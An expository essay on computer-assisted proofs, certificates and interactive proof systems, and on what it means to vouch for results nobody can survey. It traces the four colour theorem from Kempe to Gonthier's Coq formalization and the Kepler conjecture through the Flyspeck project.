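# Computer-Assisted Proofs and Interactive Proof Systems as Precedents for Vouching Without Surveying

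## What does it mean to vouch for a result that no one can survey?

A computer-assisted proof is a mathematical proof in which a computer carries out part of the reasoning, usually a part too long for people to do by hand. The best-known early case is the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem, the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. An interactive proof system, which theoretical computer scientists have studied since the 1980s, is a set of rules by which a party with little computing power can test the claims of a party with a great deal. The two subjects have separate histories, but in both, people rely on a claim although none of them has gone through everything that makes it true. Often they also publish the claim and tell others that it holds. Whether they may do so depends partly on mathematics and partly on what it means to give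 one's word.

### Proofs and their readers

A mathematical proof is a chain of statements that ends at the theorem. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) quotes the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson's description of a proof, in which each line is a simple consequence of earlier lines or of theorems already proved. The chain ultimately rests on axioms, which mathematicians adopt without proof. For example, two even numbers always add up to an even number. An even number is twice a whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2a + 2b, which equals 2(a + b), also twice a whole number. According to Hales in *Formal Proof*, this was one of the first theorems proved by a computer, in 1954.

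To survey a proof is to read it through and follow every step oneself, and a proof is surveyable if some person can do this. Philosophers have sometimes used the word more broadly. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, point out that Thomas Tymoczko, whose 1979 article on the four colour theorem started the philosophical debate, sometimes meant checking a proof step by step and sometimes meant taking in the whole proof at a glance. They suggest using the philosopher Bassler's terms, with "local surveyability" for following every step and "global surveyability" for the ability to grasp that the steps are enough to prove the theorem, which is closer to understanding.

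Most published proofs leave out routine steps and count on a trained reader to supply them. A formal proof, as Hales defines it, contains every inference back to the axioms, which usually makes it too long to read. Hales cites a calculation that writing out the number 1 alone in the basic symbols of one well-known system would take over 4 trillion symbols.

A proof can be too long for a reader to survey even if no single step is hard. Frederick Almgren's proof that higher-dimensional soap bubbles are smooth ran to 1,728 pages in preprint, and Hales would have counted himself very fortunate to work through it in a year. A reader could still survey that, but only just. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, fills 17 million lines of code, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*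 (2026). At a minute a line and 2,000 hours a year, reading it would take about 140 years. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so ordinary prose would not help. A team could divide the pages, but each member would have to trust the others' parts, and nobody would have surveyed the whole.

### True, justified, understood, vouched for

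The claim about even numbers is true, and someone who reads its proof has good reason to believe it, sees why it holds, and could tell a friend it is true and stand by that. With longer proofs, some of these can hold without the others.

Whether a result is true does not depend on anyone's reasons for believing it, and a person can have good reasons to believe a false one. Avigad (2018) recounts that Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, published a paper with a colleague in 1989, and that Carlos Simpson found a counterexample to its main result in 1998. For those nine years, a reader could have had respectable grounds for believing the result.

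Understanding is different again. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, treat a precise account of it as an open problem for philosophy, and note that it comes in degrees. Its absence is easier to recognise, as in a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav that Enayat (2026) retells in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*. Rav imagined a machine that answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical statement. Its users would have excellent grounds for believing the answers but would not know why they were right. Rav argued that mathematicians would still want proofs, because proofs carry methods and connections that a verdict lacks. Thurston (1994), in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, similarly thought that few people in the dispute over the four colour theorem doubted the theorem, but many wanted to understand it. That wish has lasted, and Quanta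 Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports a new proof decades after mathematicians accepted the theorem.

Mathematicians can also understand a proof's main ideas before anyone has checked its details. Thurston observed that experts quickly came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. They were right about the theorem, though the first version of the proof had a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor later repaired. Some mathematicians would accept a proof only if people understand it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, proposes that a proof no human can properly explain should count as incomplete, even if software has verified it. His proposal concerns what mathematicians should publish and gives no reason to think a theorem proved this way is false.

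To vouch for a result is to give others one's word that they can rely on it, and to be answerable if they cannot. The philosopher J. L. Austin thought that saying "I know" does this: "When I say 'I know', I give others my word". Someone who says "I know" and is wrong has let the hearer down, whereas someone who says only "I'm sure" has left the hearer free to accept the claim or not. Critics objected that saying "I promise" makes a promise, while saying "I know" does not make anyone know. Vaccarino Bremner (2020), in *‘When you (say you) know, you can’t be wrong’*, replies that Austin never claimed it did. The speaker makes a commitment to the people who will act on the claim.

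That commitment does not require infallibility. Austin required the speaker to have no concrete reason to suspect a mistake in the case at hand; the general fact that people err does not count as one. In one of Vaccarino Bremner's examples, Odile says she knows there is milk in the refrigerator because she bought some the day before, but Hugo has secretly finished it overnight. Odile was wrong, but she was still entitled to say she knew.

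But a guarantee adds nothing by itself. Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony* discusses the theory that hearers can gain knowledge from a speaker's taking responsibility for the truth of a statement. The theory fits the way people handle challenges, since if I am asked to defend something a friend told me, I can refer the challenger to the friend. But the friend could be lying, careless or incompetent, and then the guarantee leaves me no better off. Anyone can vouch for a claim, but whether they are entitled to depends on what grounds they have for it.

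Vouching for a result without surveying its proof is not new in mathematics, where people often rely on someone else's word. Thurston describes how, as a graduate student, he learned to cite theorems whose proofs he had not read in full. He was suspicious at first, but found that when he asked, people could produce a proof or send him to someone who could. Such referrals ordinarily end with a person who has read the proof, but when a proof is too long for anyone to read, they end with a machine's report and with people who can explain how the machine works.

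### Certificates

Some claims are much easier to check than to find. Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is composite, that is, the product of two smaller whole numbers. A person starting from nothing might divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and would succeed at the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Someone who already has the numbers 83 and 97 needs a single multiplication:

83 × 97 = 8,051.

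The two factors, 83 and 97, are a certificate, which is extra information that makes a claim easy to check. Whoever found them may have noticed that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which splits into (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or may simply have guessed. Anyone can check them by multiplying, without trusting the finder or knowing the method. With larger numbers, finding the factors becomes far harder than checking them. A computer multiplies two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, and much encryption depends on nobody being able to recover the primes from the product.

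The difficulty arises with claims that something does not exist. Avigad describes a problem of Ronald Graham's, which is to colour each positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed by computer that such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

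In the possible case, the colouring itself is the certificate. At one bit per number it takes less than a kilobyte, and a short program can check that no triple is all red or all blue. In the impossible case there is no colouring to show. There are 2 to the power 7,825 ways to colour the numbers, a 2,356-digit number, and the claim is that every one of them fails. A search program's failure to find a colouring is weak evidence that none exists, since the program may have missed something. So the three researchers had the computer produce a 200-terabyte proof that the search had covered every case. A person reading fifty characters a second without sleep would take more than 120,000 years to read it. They also published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which other people's computers can rebuild the proof, but that is about 70 million times the size of the colouring, and no human could read it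 either.

Many claims have the form "no solution exists", and some of them have short certificates. For example, every prime number has a short certificate that it is prime, even though being prime means having no factors other than 1 and itself. For many other such claims, nobody knows a short certificate, so computer scientists looked for methods in which the checker asks questions as well as reading.

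### Provers and verifiers

In that research, the prover is the party that makes and defends a claim, and the verifier is the weaker party that checks the claim and accepts or rejects it. The verifier has to allow for the possibility that the prover is both brilliant and lying. In the factoring example, the prover sends 83 and 97, and the verifier multiplies them.

A useful method of checking needs two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim. Soundness means that the verifier does not accept a false one, whatever the prover tries. Checking factors to confirm that a number is composite has both properties, because every composite number has factors to send, and no two smaller whole numbers multiply to a prime such as 8,053. Either property alone is useless, since a verifier could achieve completeness by accepting every claim or soundness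 by rejecting every claim.

If the verifier asks random questions, soundness becomes probabilistic. For example, a colour-blind man has two pens that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man puts the pens behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can answer correctly every time. If the pens are identical, the friend can only guess, and the probability of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. This probability is the soundness error. After twenty correct answers, the man has very good grounds for believing that the pens differ, even though he still doesn't know what red looks like.

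One in a million is the chance that a false claim passes the test, not the chance that a claim that passed is false. If a million false claims were tested, about one would pass. How far to trust an accepted claim also depends on what share of the claims tested are false.

### Answering for a result and answering for a procedure

Soundness is a property of a method of checking, so a person can vouch for a method's soundness without vouching for any particular claim. Someone who vouches for a result, such as that 8,051 is composite, tells others that it is true and that they can rely on it. Vouching for a procedure means telling them that it is a good way to produce or check results, and that whoever used it did so properly.

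The two promises fail in different circumstances. Suppose the pens are identical and the friend still guesses right twenty times. Anyone who vouched for the result was wrong, but anyone who vouched only for the procedure, and gave its error as one in a million, was not. Now suppose the pens do differ in colour, but the man forgot to hide them while he swapped them. The result is still true, but anyone who vouched for the procedure has to explain why it wasn't followed.

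Mathematicians sometimes vouch for a result and sometimes only report the checks they ran. After the Riemann hypothesis proof appeared, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a proof checker and its library of mathematics, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) listed the checks he had run, reported that they finished without errors and published the scripts so that others could repeat them. Experts also sometimes decline to vouch, as Avigad recounts of Hales's proof about the densest packing of spheres, whose referees cautioned that they lacked the resources to review the computer code and vouch for it.

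People who hear that a procedure is sound usually want to know whether they can rely on the result. On Austin's test, a low soundness error does not seem to bar anyone from telling them they can, because it applies to every case alike and gives no particular reason to suspect this one. But anyone who says this also promises that the procedure checked the claim people care about, and a faultless check of 8,051 does not help someone who asked about 8,053.

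Artificial intelligence has made this question urgent because people now have to answer for decisions whose grounds they cannot follow. This has already happened in mathematics. Tao reports that a public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős holds dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert has volunteered to "verify and vouch for them", and several submitters say they are not qualified to do so. The Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI that the International Mathematical Union endorsed in 2026, keeps responsibility for results with humans. People outside mathematics are in much the same position. A loan officer who signs a refusal that a model recommended has to answer to the applicant, and a doctor who acts on a model's reading of a scan has to answer to the patient, whether or not they can retrace how the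 model produced its output.

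## Why did mathematicians accept the four colour theorem?

The first proof of the four colour theorem that mathematicians accepted was wrong. Alfred Kempe published it in 1879. Other mathematicians could survey it, and Quanta Magazine's *The Colorful Problem That Has Long Frustrated Mathematicians* reports that they took it to be correct for over a decade. Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. A fair test of machine checking compares it with what human readers actually achieve, and here they missed a mistake even though the problem was well known.

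### Kempe's argument and its flaw

If the theorem were false, some maps would need five colours. One with the fewest countries is called a minimal counterexample, and any map with fewer countries would need at most four colours. Kempe tried to show that a minimal counterexample cannot exist.

The argument is easier to follow on a graph, with a dot (a vertex) for each country and a line (an edge) joining any two countries that share a border. The task is to colour the vertices so that any two joined by an edge have different colours. A vertex's degree is its number of neighbours. Adding edges can only make colouring harder, so it is enough to consider graphs whose edges divide the plane into triangles.

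Euler's formula relates the numbers of vertices, edges and regions in such a graph: V − E + F = 2. Each triangle has three edges and each edge borders two triangles, so 3F = 2E, and the formula becomes

2E = 6V − 12.

Every edge has two ends, so 2E is also the sum of all the degrees. The average degree is therefore less than six, so some vertex must have five neighbours or fewer.

If that vertex has at most three neighbours, we can remove it, colour the smaller graph with four colours, and put it back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, so one is free.

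Now suppose the vertex v has four neighbours a, b, c and d, in order around it. Remove v and colour the rest. The only difficult case is when all four neighbours have different colours, say a red, b green, c blue and d yellow. Starting from a, collect every vertex you can reach through red and blue vertices alone. This set is a Kempe chain. If it does not include c, swap red and blue throughout the chain. The swap creates no clash, because any red or blue neighbour of a vertex in the chain is also in the chain. Now a and c are both blue, so v can be red.

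If the chain does include c, it contains a path from a to c. That path and v form a closed loop, with b on one side and d on the other. The green and yellow chain starting at b cannot cross the loop, so it never reaches d. Swapping its colours turns b yellow, which leaves green for v. Either way four colours are enough, so a minimal counterexample has no vertex of degree four. This part of Kempe's proof was correct, and *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) still uses it.

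When v had five neighbours, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps. Suppose the colours around v run red, blue, red, green, yellow, and no single swap frees a colour. Kempe turned the first red neighbour green by swapping the colours in a red-green chain, and the second yellow by swapping the colours in a red-yellow chain, so that v could be red. Each swap works by itself, but a green vertex in one chain may be next to a yellow vertex in the other, and making both swaps turns both vertices red. Heawood could not repair this step, but he showed that Kempe's method proves five colours are enough.

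### What Appel and Haken did

Kempe's method failed for a single vertex of degree five, so later mathematicians tried larger groups of vertices. A configuration is a small connected group of vertices with given degrees, and its ring is the circuit of vertices around it. A configuration is reducible if reasoning like Kempe's shows that no minimal counterexample contains it. In 1913 George Birkhoff proved that a group of four vertices of degree five, with a ring of six, is reducible. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, explains that there are essentially 31 ways to colour that ring. Sixteen of them extend directly to the four vertices inside, and colour swaps convert the other fifteen into ones that do. The number of colourings to check grows quickly with the size of the ring, reaching 199,291 for a ring of fourteen.

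The other ingredient is an unavoidable set, a list of configurations such that every map contains at least one of them. If every configuration in the set is reducible, the theorem follows, because a minimal counterexample would have to contain a reducible configuration, which is impossible. Kempe's set, the single vertices of degree five or less, was unavoidable, but his proof failed because he could not reduce the vertex of degree five.

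Heinrich Heesch invented a method for proving that a list is unavoidable, which Haken later named discharging. Each vertex starts with a charge of 6 minus its degree, and by Euler's formula the charges add up to 12. The prover then moves charge between neighbours, which cannot change the total, and shows that if a map contained nothing on the list, no vertex would end up with a positive charge, contradicting the total of 12.

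Appel and Haken, in their account of the proof, give a small example in which the list has two items, a pair of adjacent vertices of degree five and a vertex of degree five next to one of degree six. Kempe's argument already covers vertices of degree four or less, so suppose a graph has none of those and neither item. Each vertex of degree five has a charge of 1, and all five of its neighbours have degree seven or more. It gives one fifth to each of them and ends with zero. Vertices of degree six start with zero and stay there. A vertex of degree seven starts at −1 and would need six neighbours of degree five to rise above zero, but two of those six would be adjacent. A vertex of degree eight starts at −2 and gains at most 8/5, and vertices of higher degree end further below zero. No vertex ends with positive charge, yet the total is 12, which is a contradiction, so the list is unavoidable.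 The example doesn't prove the theorem, because neither item is reducible.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, needed 487 discharging rules to get a list that was both unavoidable and reducible, whereas the example has one. They used a program for the discharging until late 1975, but dropped it because improving it further would have meant major rewriting. They then worked by hand through about 10,000 neighbourhoods of positively charged vertices. With help from the graduate student John Koch, they used computers to test whether more than 2,000 configurations were reducible, which took 1,200 hours on three machines. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would have taken someone five years of 40-hour weeks.

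Accounts of the list's size differ. Wilson gives 1,936 configurations in the preprint of July 1976 and 1,482 in the published version, while Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, gives 1,834. Most of the reduction came from removing redundant entries, either repeats or configurations that contained smaller ones on the list.

### Who checked it, and what they found

Before the announcement, Haken, Appel and Haken's daughter Dorothea read one another's sections. Appel's daughter Laurel then spent a month on the 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, mostly typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and repairing the rest took five days. Haken found this reassuring. If a configuration turned out not to be reducible, the authors could usually replace it with others, as they had done many times.

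An earlier attempt depended on a single configuration. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the theorem would follow if this configuration passed a standard test of reducibility. Heesch recognised it from his list of configurations that had passed. Shimamoto asked for a recheck anyway, and after 26 hours the computer showed that it failed. With Appel and Haken's method, a single failure of this kind would only have required a repair. The ability to repair such failures is a good reason to believe the theorem, though a proof with a faulty case is incomplete until someone repairs it.

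The *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* published the proof in December 1977, along with 450 pages of diagrams and explanations on microfiche. Appel and Haken had chosen the journal partly so that they could suggest expert referees. Frank Allaire, who was close to a proof of his own, refereed the reducibility part, and Jean Mayer refereed the discharging. According to Appel and Haken, the referees checked the discharging from the complete notes and the reducibility by running an independent program. Appel spent much of a sabbatical in France going through the discharging with Mayer step by step. Mayer's check was careful, but it was not fully independent because Appel was answering questions throughout.

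Many mathematicians were uneasy all the same. When Haken presented the proof in Toronto in August 1976, an eyewitness who had expected an ovation heard "polite applause". People in the audience worried that the hundreds of pages of computer printout might contain an error. *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) quotes Pierre Deligne, a leading mathematician, who did not believe in proofs done on a computer, because he believed a proof only if he understood it. The head of one mathematics department would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. But William Tutte, an authority on graph theory who had publicly doubted that the approach would work, endorsed the proof at once.

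Some of the criticism came from the wish for understanding, which Thurston described. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the proof did not explain why the theorem is true and made the answer look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". No amount of checking could meet that objection. Philosophers went further and asked whether anyone could know from such a proof that the theorem is true.

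By the early 1980s a rumour had spread that the proof contained a serious error. It probably began with Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student who had found a mistake in the discharging procedure. Haken took two weeks to correct it. The only other errors Wilson reports are one in the drawing of a configuration and a few misprints. Gonthier also writes, in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, that the small errors people found were in the manual case analysis. In 1989 Appel and Haken published a book that corrected the known errors and printed the microfiche pages.

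The audience in Toronto had worried about the printouts, but the mistakes turned up in the work that people had done by hand. This does not prove that the programs were faultless. They were written in assembly language, a notation close to the machine's own instructions, and readers could check the hand analysis far more easily, so they were more likely to find its errors. The stronger evidence for the computer part is that a referee got the same results with a different program.

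### A proof that anyone could rerun

In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas decided to find out whether the theorem was true. They write in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997) that the original proof "has not been fully accepted". They thought the use of a computer might be a necessary evil, but they were more disturbed that the hand-checked part was so complicated and that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it. They started to read the proof and soon gave up. To test the computer part, they would have had to write their own programs and type in descriptions of some 1,400 graphs.

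They spent a year making a new proof along the same lines. The new proof uses an unavoidable set of 633 configurations and only 32 discharging rules. They wrote out the proof of unavoidability in a form that a computer could check in a few minutes, or a person in a few months. The reducibility part still required a computer. They put the programs and data online, and Gašper Fijavž later wrote independent programs to check the result.

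They got the set of configurations down to 591 by using every known method of reduction, but some of those methods needed a lot of computing time, and one needed an intricate safety argument that they wanted to do by hand. They judged it "too dangerous and complicated" and accepted a longer list to keep the argument easy. Extra configurations added little work for the computer, while every extra subtlety in the human part was another chance for a mistake like Kempe's.

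### Gonthier's formal proof

Readers of the 1997 proof could check its text, but they still had to trust its programs. In *Formal Proof—The Four-Color Theorem* (2008), Georges Gonthier points out that running the same code many times is weak evidence, since every run repeats any mistake in the code. An independently written program is better, although two programmers can misread the same instruction. John McCarthy had proposed a remedy in his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986). He wanted a program that came with a proof that "if the program says yes, the theorem is true", and he wanted software to check that proof.

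In 2000 Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, set out to prove part of the 1997 code correct in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether his specification was right, because a program can meet its specification and still compute something other than what the mathematical argument needs. He saw no way to settle this except to formalize the entire theorem, which he finished doing in 2005.

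Gonthier kept the 633 configurations from the 1997 proof. A single configuration can involve 20 million cases, so writing out each reduction step by step was impractical. Instead, he wrote a program to test reducibility and proved in Coq that whenever it returns "true", the configuration is reducible. Coq could then run the program and use its answers in the proof. He also wrote formal arguments for some cases that the 1997 programs had not covered.

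The whole proof runs to about 60,000 lines, but a sceptical reader can skip nearly all of them. The reader has to check that the formal statement means what people mean by the four colour theorem, which involves reading about 30 lines on maps and 200 on real numbers. According to Gonthier, the reader also has to trust Coq (whose kernel accepts or rejects each step), the compiler that built it, the operating system and the processor. None of these was made for this theorem, and people use them constantly for other work, where faults have a good chance of showing up.

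### What changed people's minds

Most of the change seems to have come with the 1997 proof. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians accepted it immediately. Gonthier, who had reason to emphasise formal checking, wrote that the 1997 proof and the 1989 book had already cleared up most doubts about the theorem. The referees had rerun the computations by 1977, but that was not enough by itself because the hand-checked part remained long and tedious. Robertson and colleagues simplified that part and let anyone rerun it too.

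Twenty years had also passed without anyone finding a serious error, and mathematicians had become used to computers. Nobody seems to have surveyed their opinions before and after the proof appeared, so it is hard to say how much the proof itself contributed to the theorem's acceptance.

Wilson thinks that Gonthier's work finally allowed the doubters to consider the problem solved, though there can't have been many left. Its larger effect was that after 2005, someone vouching for the theorem could rely on a short formal statement and widely used software, instead of on special-purpose programs being correct, as they still did after 1997.

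Formal checking is still not a condition of acceptance, even for this theorem. The proof that Inoue and colleagues posted in March 2026 uses more than 8,200 configurations, and a major computer science conference accepted it without a formal version. It also proves a new result, that large maps contain many reducible configurations far enough apart to be handled at the same time, which gives a much faster way of colouring them. The computer checks take a couple of hours on a machine with 256 processor cores. Inoue and colleagues explain that a formal proof would need a proof assistant with an accepted formal account of C++, the programming language they used. They published their code and described each algorithm in enough detail for readers to compare the code with the description. They also asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to check the work, but noted that this did not guarantee correctness.

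## How did a proof assistant settle the Kepler conjecture when twelve referees could not?

In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that equal balls cannot fill space more tightly than in a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. In this arrangement, called the face-centred cubic packing, the balls fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. Like Appel and Haken's proof, it combined a long text with computations, but the computations were far larger, and twelve referees gave up checking it after four years. Hales then led a project to rebuild the proof inside proof assistants, which took until 2014.

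### The shape of the proof

A packing contains infinitely many balls, so the first task is to reduce the problem to one ball and its neighbours. In 1953 László Fejes Tóth proposed assigning each ball a share of the space around it and proving that no ball fills more than 74 per cent of its share. The obvious share is everything closer to that ball's centre than to any other centre. This works for discs on a table but fails for balls in space. Jeffrey Lagarias explains in his introduction to Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* (2011) that twelve balls can surround a thirteenth so that it fills about 75.5 per cent of its share. A crowded ball's share therefore has to include some of its neighbours' space, and Hales and Ferguson needed 49 pages to set out how they divided and scored the space.

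They then supposed that some ball and its neighbours exceeded the bound, and looked for a contradiction. They recorded the arrangement of the neighbours as a graph and showed that this graph would have to meet a long list of conditions. They called graphs that meet these conditions tame. They did the rest of the proof by computer, in three separate sets of calculations. In one, a Java program listed the tame graphs, of which there were about 5,000.

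Other programs ruled these graphs out one at a time, using some 100,000 linear programs. A linear program is a list of inequalities in which the unknowns are only added together or multiplied by fixed numbers. Geometry involves squares and angles, which don't fit this form, so Hales and Ferguson replaced them with new unknowns. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. Suppose a counterexample would need a number x that is at least 2 and satisfies x + x² ≤ 3. Write y for x², and keep only the fact that y is at least 4. Then x + y must be at least 6 and at most 3, which is impossible, so no such counterexample exists.

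The remaining programs proved about a thousand inequalities between geometric quantities, most with several variables. A computer cannot try every real number, so the programs used interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges that are certain to contain the true value. For example, suppose the claim is that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. Over that range arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so the difference lies between −0.11 and 1.22 and could still be negative. Splitting the range at 1.5 gives tighter bounds. In the lower half arctan x is at most 0.99, so the difference is at least 0.01. In the upper half the difference is at least 1.5 − 1.11, or 0.39, which proves the claim. The inequalities in the Kepler proof needed better approximations and a great many splits.

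### What the referees could not do

The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, invited Hales to submit the proof in 1998. At the time, it had teams of referees check computer proofs thoroughly. *Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004) reports that this had worked before. Robert MacPherson, an editor, said the editors had hoped a complete check would build confidence in such proofs. Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son, led the twelve-member panel. Much of the work took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest.

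The referees received about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of code and data. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, a later paper by Hales, Harrison and colleagues, describes more than 50,000 lines of code by Hales in several languages and 137,000 lines of C by Ferguson, with much copying. The 1997 proof of the four colour theorem needed fewer than 3,000 lines. Hales and Ferguson had run many programs thousands of times over four years, and some calculations that the text relied on were hard to find in the files. They had optimized the code heavily to save computing time, often without adding comments. The interval arithmetic depended on the processor's rounding direction, which the code changed in at least 400 places, and each change affected all the arithmetic that followed.

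Nobody could go through all of this, so the referees tested particular claims and studied the reasoning behind the programs. After four years, Fejes Tóth reported that he was 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, but that the panel could not certify it. MacPherson told a meeting at the Royal Society in 2004 that "everywhere they looked it was just as Hales said." He said the plan to verify the proof completely had failed.

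The 99 per cent expressed Fejes Tóth's confidence and was not a calculated soundness error. Spot checks tend to catch recurring mistakes but miss one that occurs only once, and a single missing graph would have left the conjecture unproved. MacPherson quoted Ian Stewart's comparison of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to *War and Peace* and Hales's proof to a telephone directory. The manuscript was also harder to check because it consisted of several papers whose notation varied, and MacPherson wondered in a letter to Hales whether a clearer one would have led to a definite answer.

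The *Annals of Mathematics* then changed its policy. According to the statement on its *Editorial Board* page, referees still check the human part of a computer-assisted proof in the usual way, but they might not check the computer part line by line. Instead they examine the authors' precautions against errors, such as using interval arithmetic, repeating calculations and writing "transparent surveyable code". The editors call code surveyable if an interested person can easily confirm that it does essentially what its authors say, which is much less than following every step. In effect, the journal vouches for the text and the authors' precautions, but not for each computed result.

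The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and *Discrete & Computational Geometry* published the full proof in 2006. According to *Formal proof completed for Kepler’s conjecture on sphere packing*, the *Annals* had planned to attach a caveat but left it out. Hales had already announced a project to produce a formal proof, in January 2003. *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2022) describes the project as an attempt to bypass the referees.

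### How a proof assistant checks a step

A proof assistant needs an exact language for writing statements and a fixed list of rules for deriving new theorems from old ones. HOL Light, the one Hales chose, has ten rules and three axioms. Roughly, the axioms are that infinitely many things exist, that two functions are equal if they always give the same output, and that one can make infinitely many arbitrary choices at once. Users must define everything else from these, including the real numbers and π.

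Users write programs to find the individual steps of a long proof, and those programs have bugs. In the 1970s the computer scientist Robin Milner designed a system called LCF in which such bugs could not lead to false theorems. In his design, "theorem" is a type of data, just as "whole number" is, and the programming language lets only the kernel create data of that type. The kernel contains a short function for each rule, which checks that the rule applies to the existing theorems it is given and returns a new theorem. Other programs can call these functions in any order but cannot make a theorem any other way. A faulty program may therefore fail to find a proof, or prove something useless, but it cannot produce a theorem that does not follow from the axioms. This guarantee depends on the kernel and the programming language working properly, and HOL Light's kernel is only a few hundred lines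 long.

Suppose that HOL Light already has the theorem 2 + 2 = 4, and a user wants 4 = 2 + 2. None of the ten rules allows swapping the two sides of an equation, so the swap needs a proof, which uses three rules:

- Anything equals itself.
- Equal functions applied to equal inputs give equal outputs.
- If two statements are equal, meaning that both are true or both are false, and the first is a theorem, then so is the second.

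With the symbol ⊢ marking a theorem, the derivation is:

1. ⊢ 2 + 2 = 4, which HOL Light already has.
2. ⊢ 2 + 2 = 2 + 2, because anything equals itself.
3. ⊢ (2 + 2 = 2 + 2) = (4 = 2 + 2). By line 1, 2 + 2 and 4 are equal inputs, so putting either of them in front of "= 2 + 2" gives equal statements.
4. ⊢ 4 = 2 + 2. Line 3 equates two statements, and line 2 is the first of them.

Line 3 takes three of the derivation's five function calls, because HOL Light treats the equals sign as a function that takes its left side and then its right. For line 4, the kernel compares line 2 with the first half of line 3, symbol by symbol. If a faulty program supplied line 1 instead of line 2, the symbols would not match, and the kernel would return an error instead of a theorem. None of this requires the kernel to do arithmetic, and the same comparisons work in a proof about packed balls.

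A kernel of this kind checks each step as it happens and normally keeps only the resulting theorem. Another safeguard comes from the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who began designing a language for computer-checked proofs in the 1960s. The de Bruijn criterion, as it is now known, requires a proof assistant to be able to write out the complete proof in a form that a simple, independent program can check. Sceptics can then write the checking program themselves instead of trusting the software that found the proof. A system with Milner's design can also meet the criterion if someone adapts the kernel to record its steps.

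### Twenty work-years of formalization

The project was called Flyspeck, from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". The team announced the project's completion on 10 August 2014 and published the official account in 2017. The work took an estimated 20 work-years and produced about half a million lines of proof, mostly from groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi. Anyone could run a colleague's proof through the kernel, so the groups did not have to take one another's proofs on trust.

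The team formalized a rewritten version of the 1998 proof. When Hales expanded the original text for formalization, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a simpler way to divide space, which needed more computing but much less text, and Hales rewrote the proof around it. The formal proof establishes the conjecture, but Hales and colleagues write that they cannot assert that the original proof was free of errors.

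In the formal statement the balls have radius 1, so a packing is a set of centres that are all at least 2 apart. The theorem says that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

centres. To see what this has to do with 74 per cent, note that each ball has volume 4π/3 and the sphere has volume 4πr³/3. Apart from balls that cross the edge, the number of centres divided by r³ is the share of the sphere that the balls fill. By the theorem this is at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r shrinks towards zero as the sphere grows. The statement itself never mentions volume, which leaves fewer definitions to check. The team also proved a theorem showing that the basic definitions mean what people expect. For example, the formal square root of a positive number, when squared, gives back that number.

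Proof assistants also had to check the computations. For each linear program, ordinary software found multipliers that made the inequalities add up to a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −0.3. The multipliers are a certificate, so HOL Light only had to check the sum. Checking all 43,078 linear programs took about 15 hours. The nonlinear inequalities took much longer, about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's cloud service, because HOL Light carried out every piece of arithmetic as a series of logical steps. A second run at Radboud University gave identical results.

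Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow handled the tame graphs in another proof assistant, Isabelle. They rewrote the Java program as definitions in Isabelle's logic, proved that it would find every tame graph, and ran it. For the revised proof, the program went through about two billion graphs and produced a list of 18,762.

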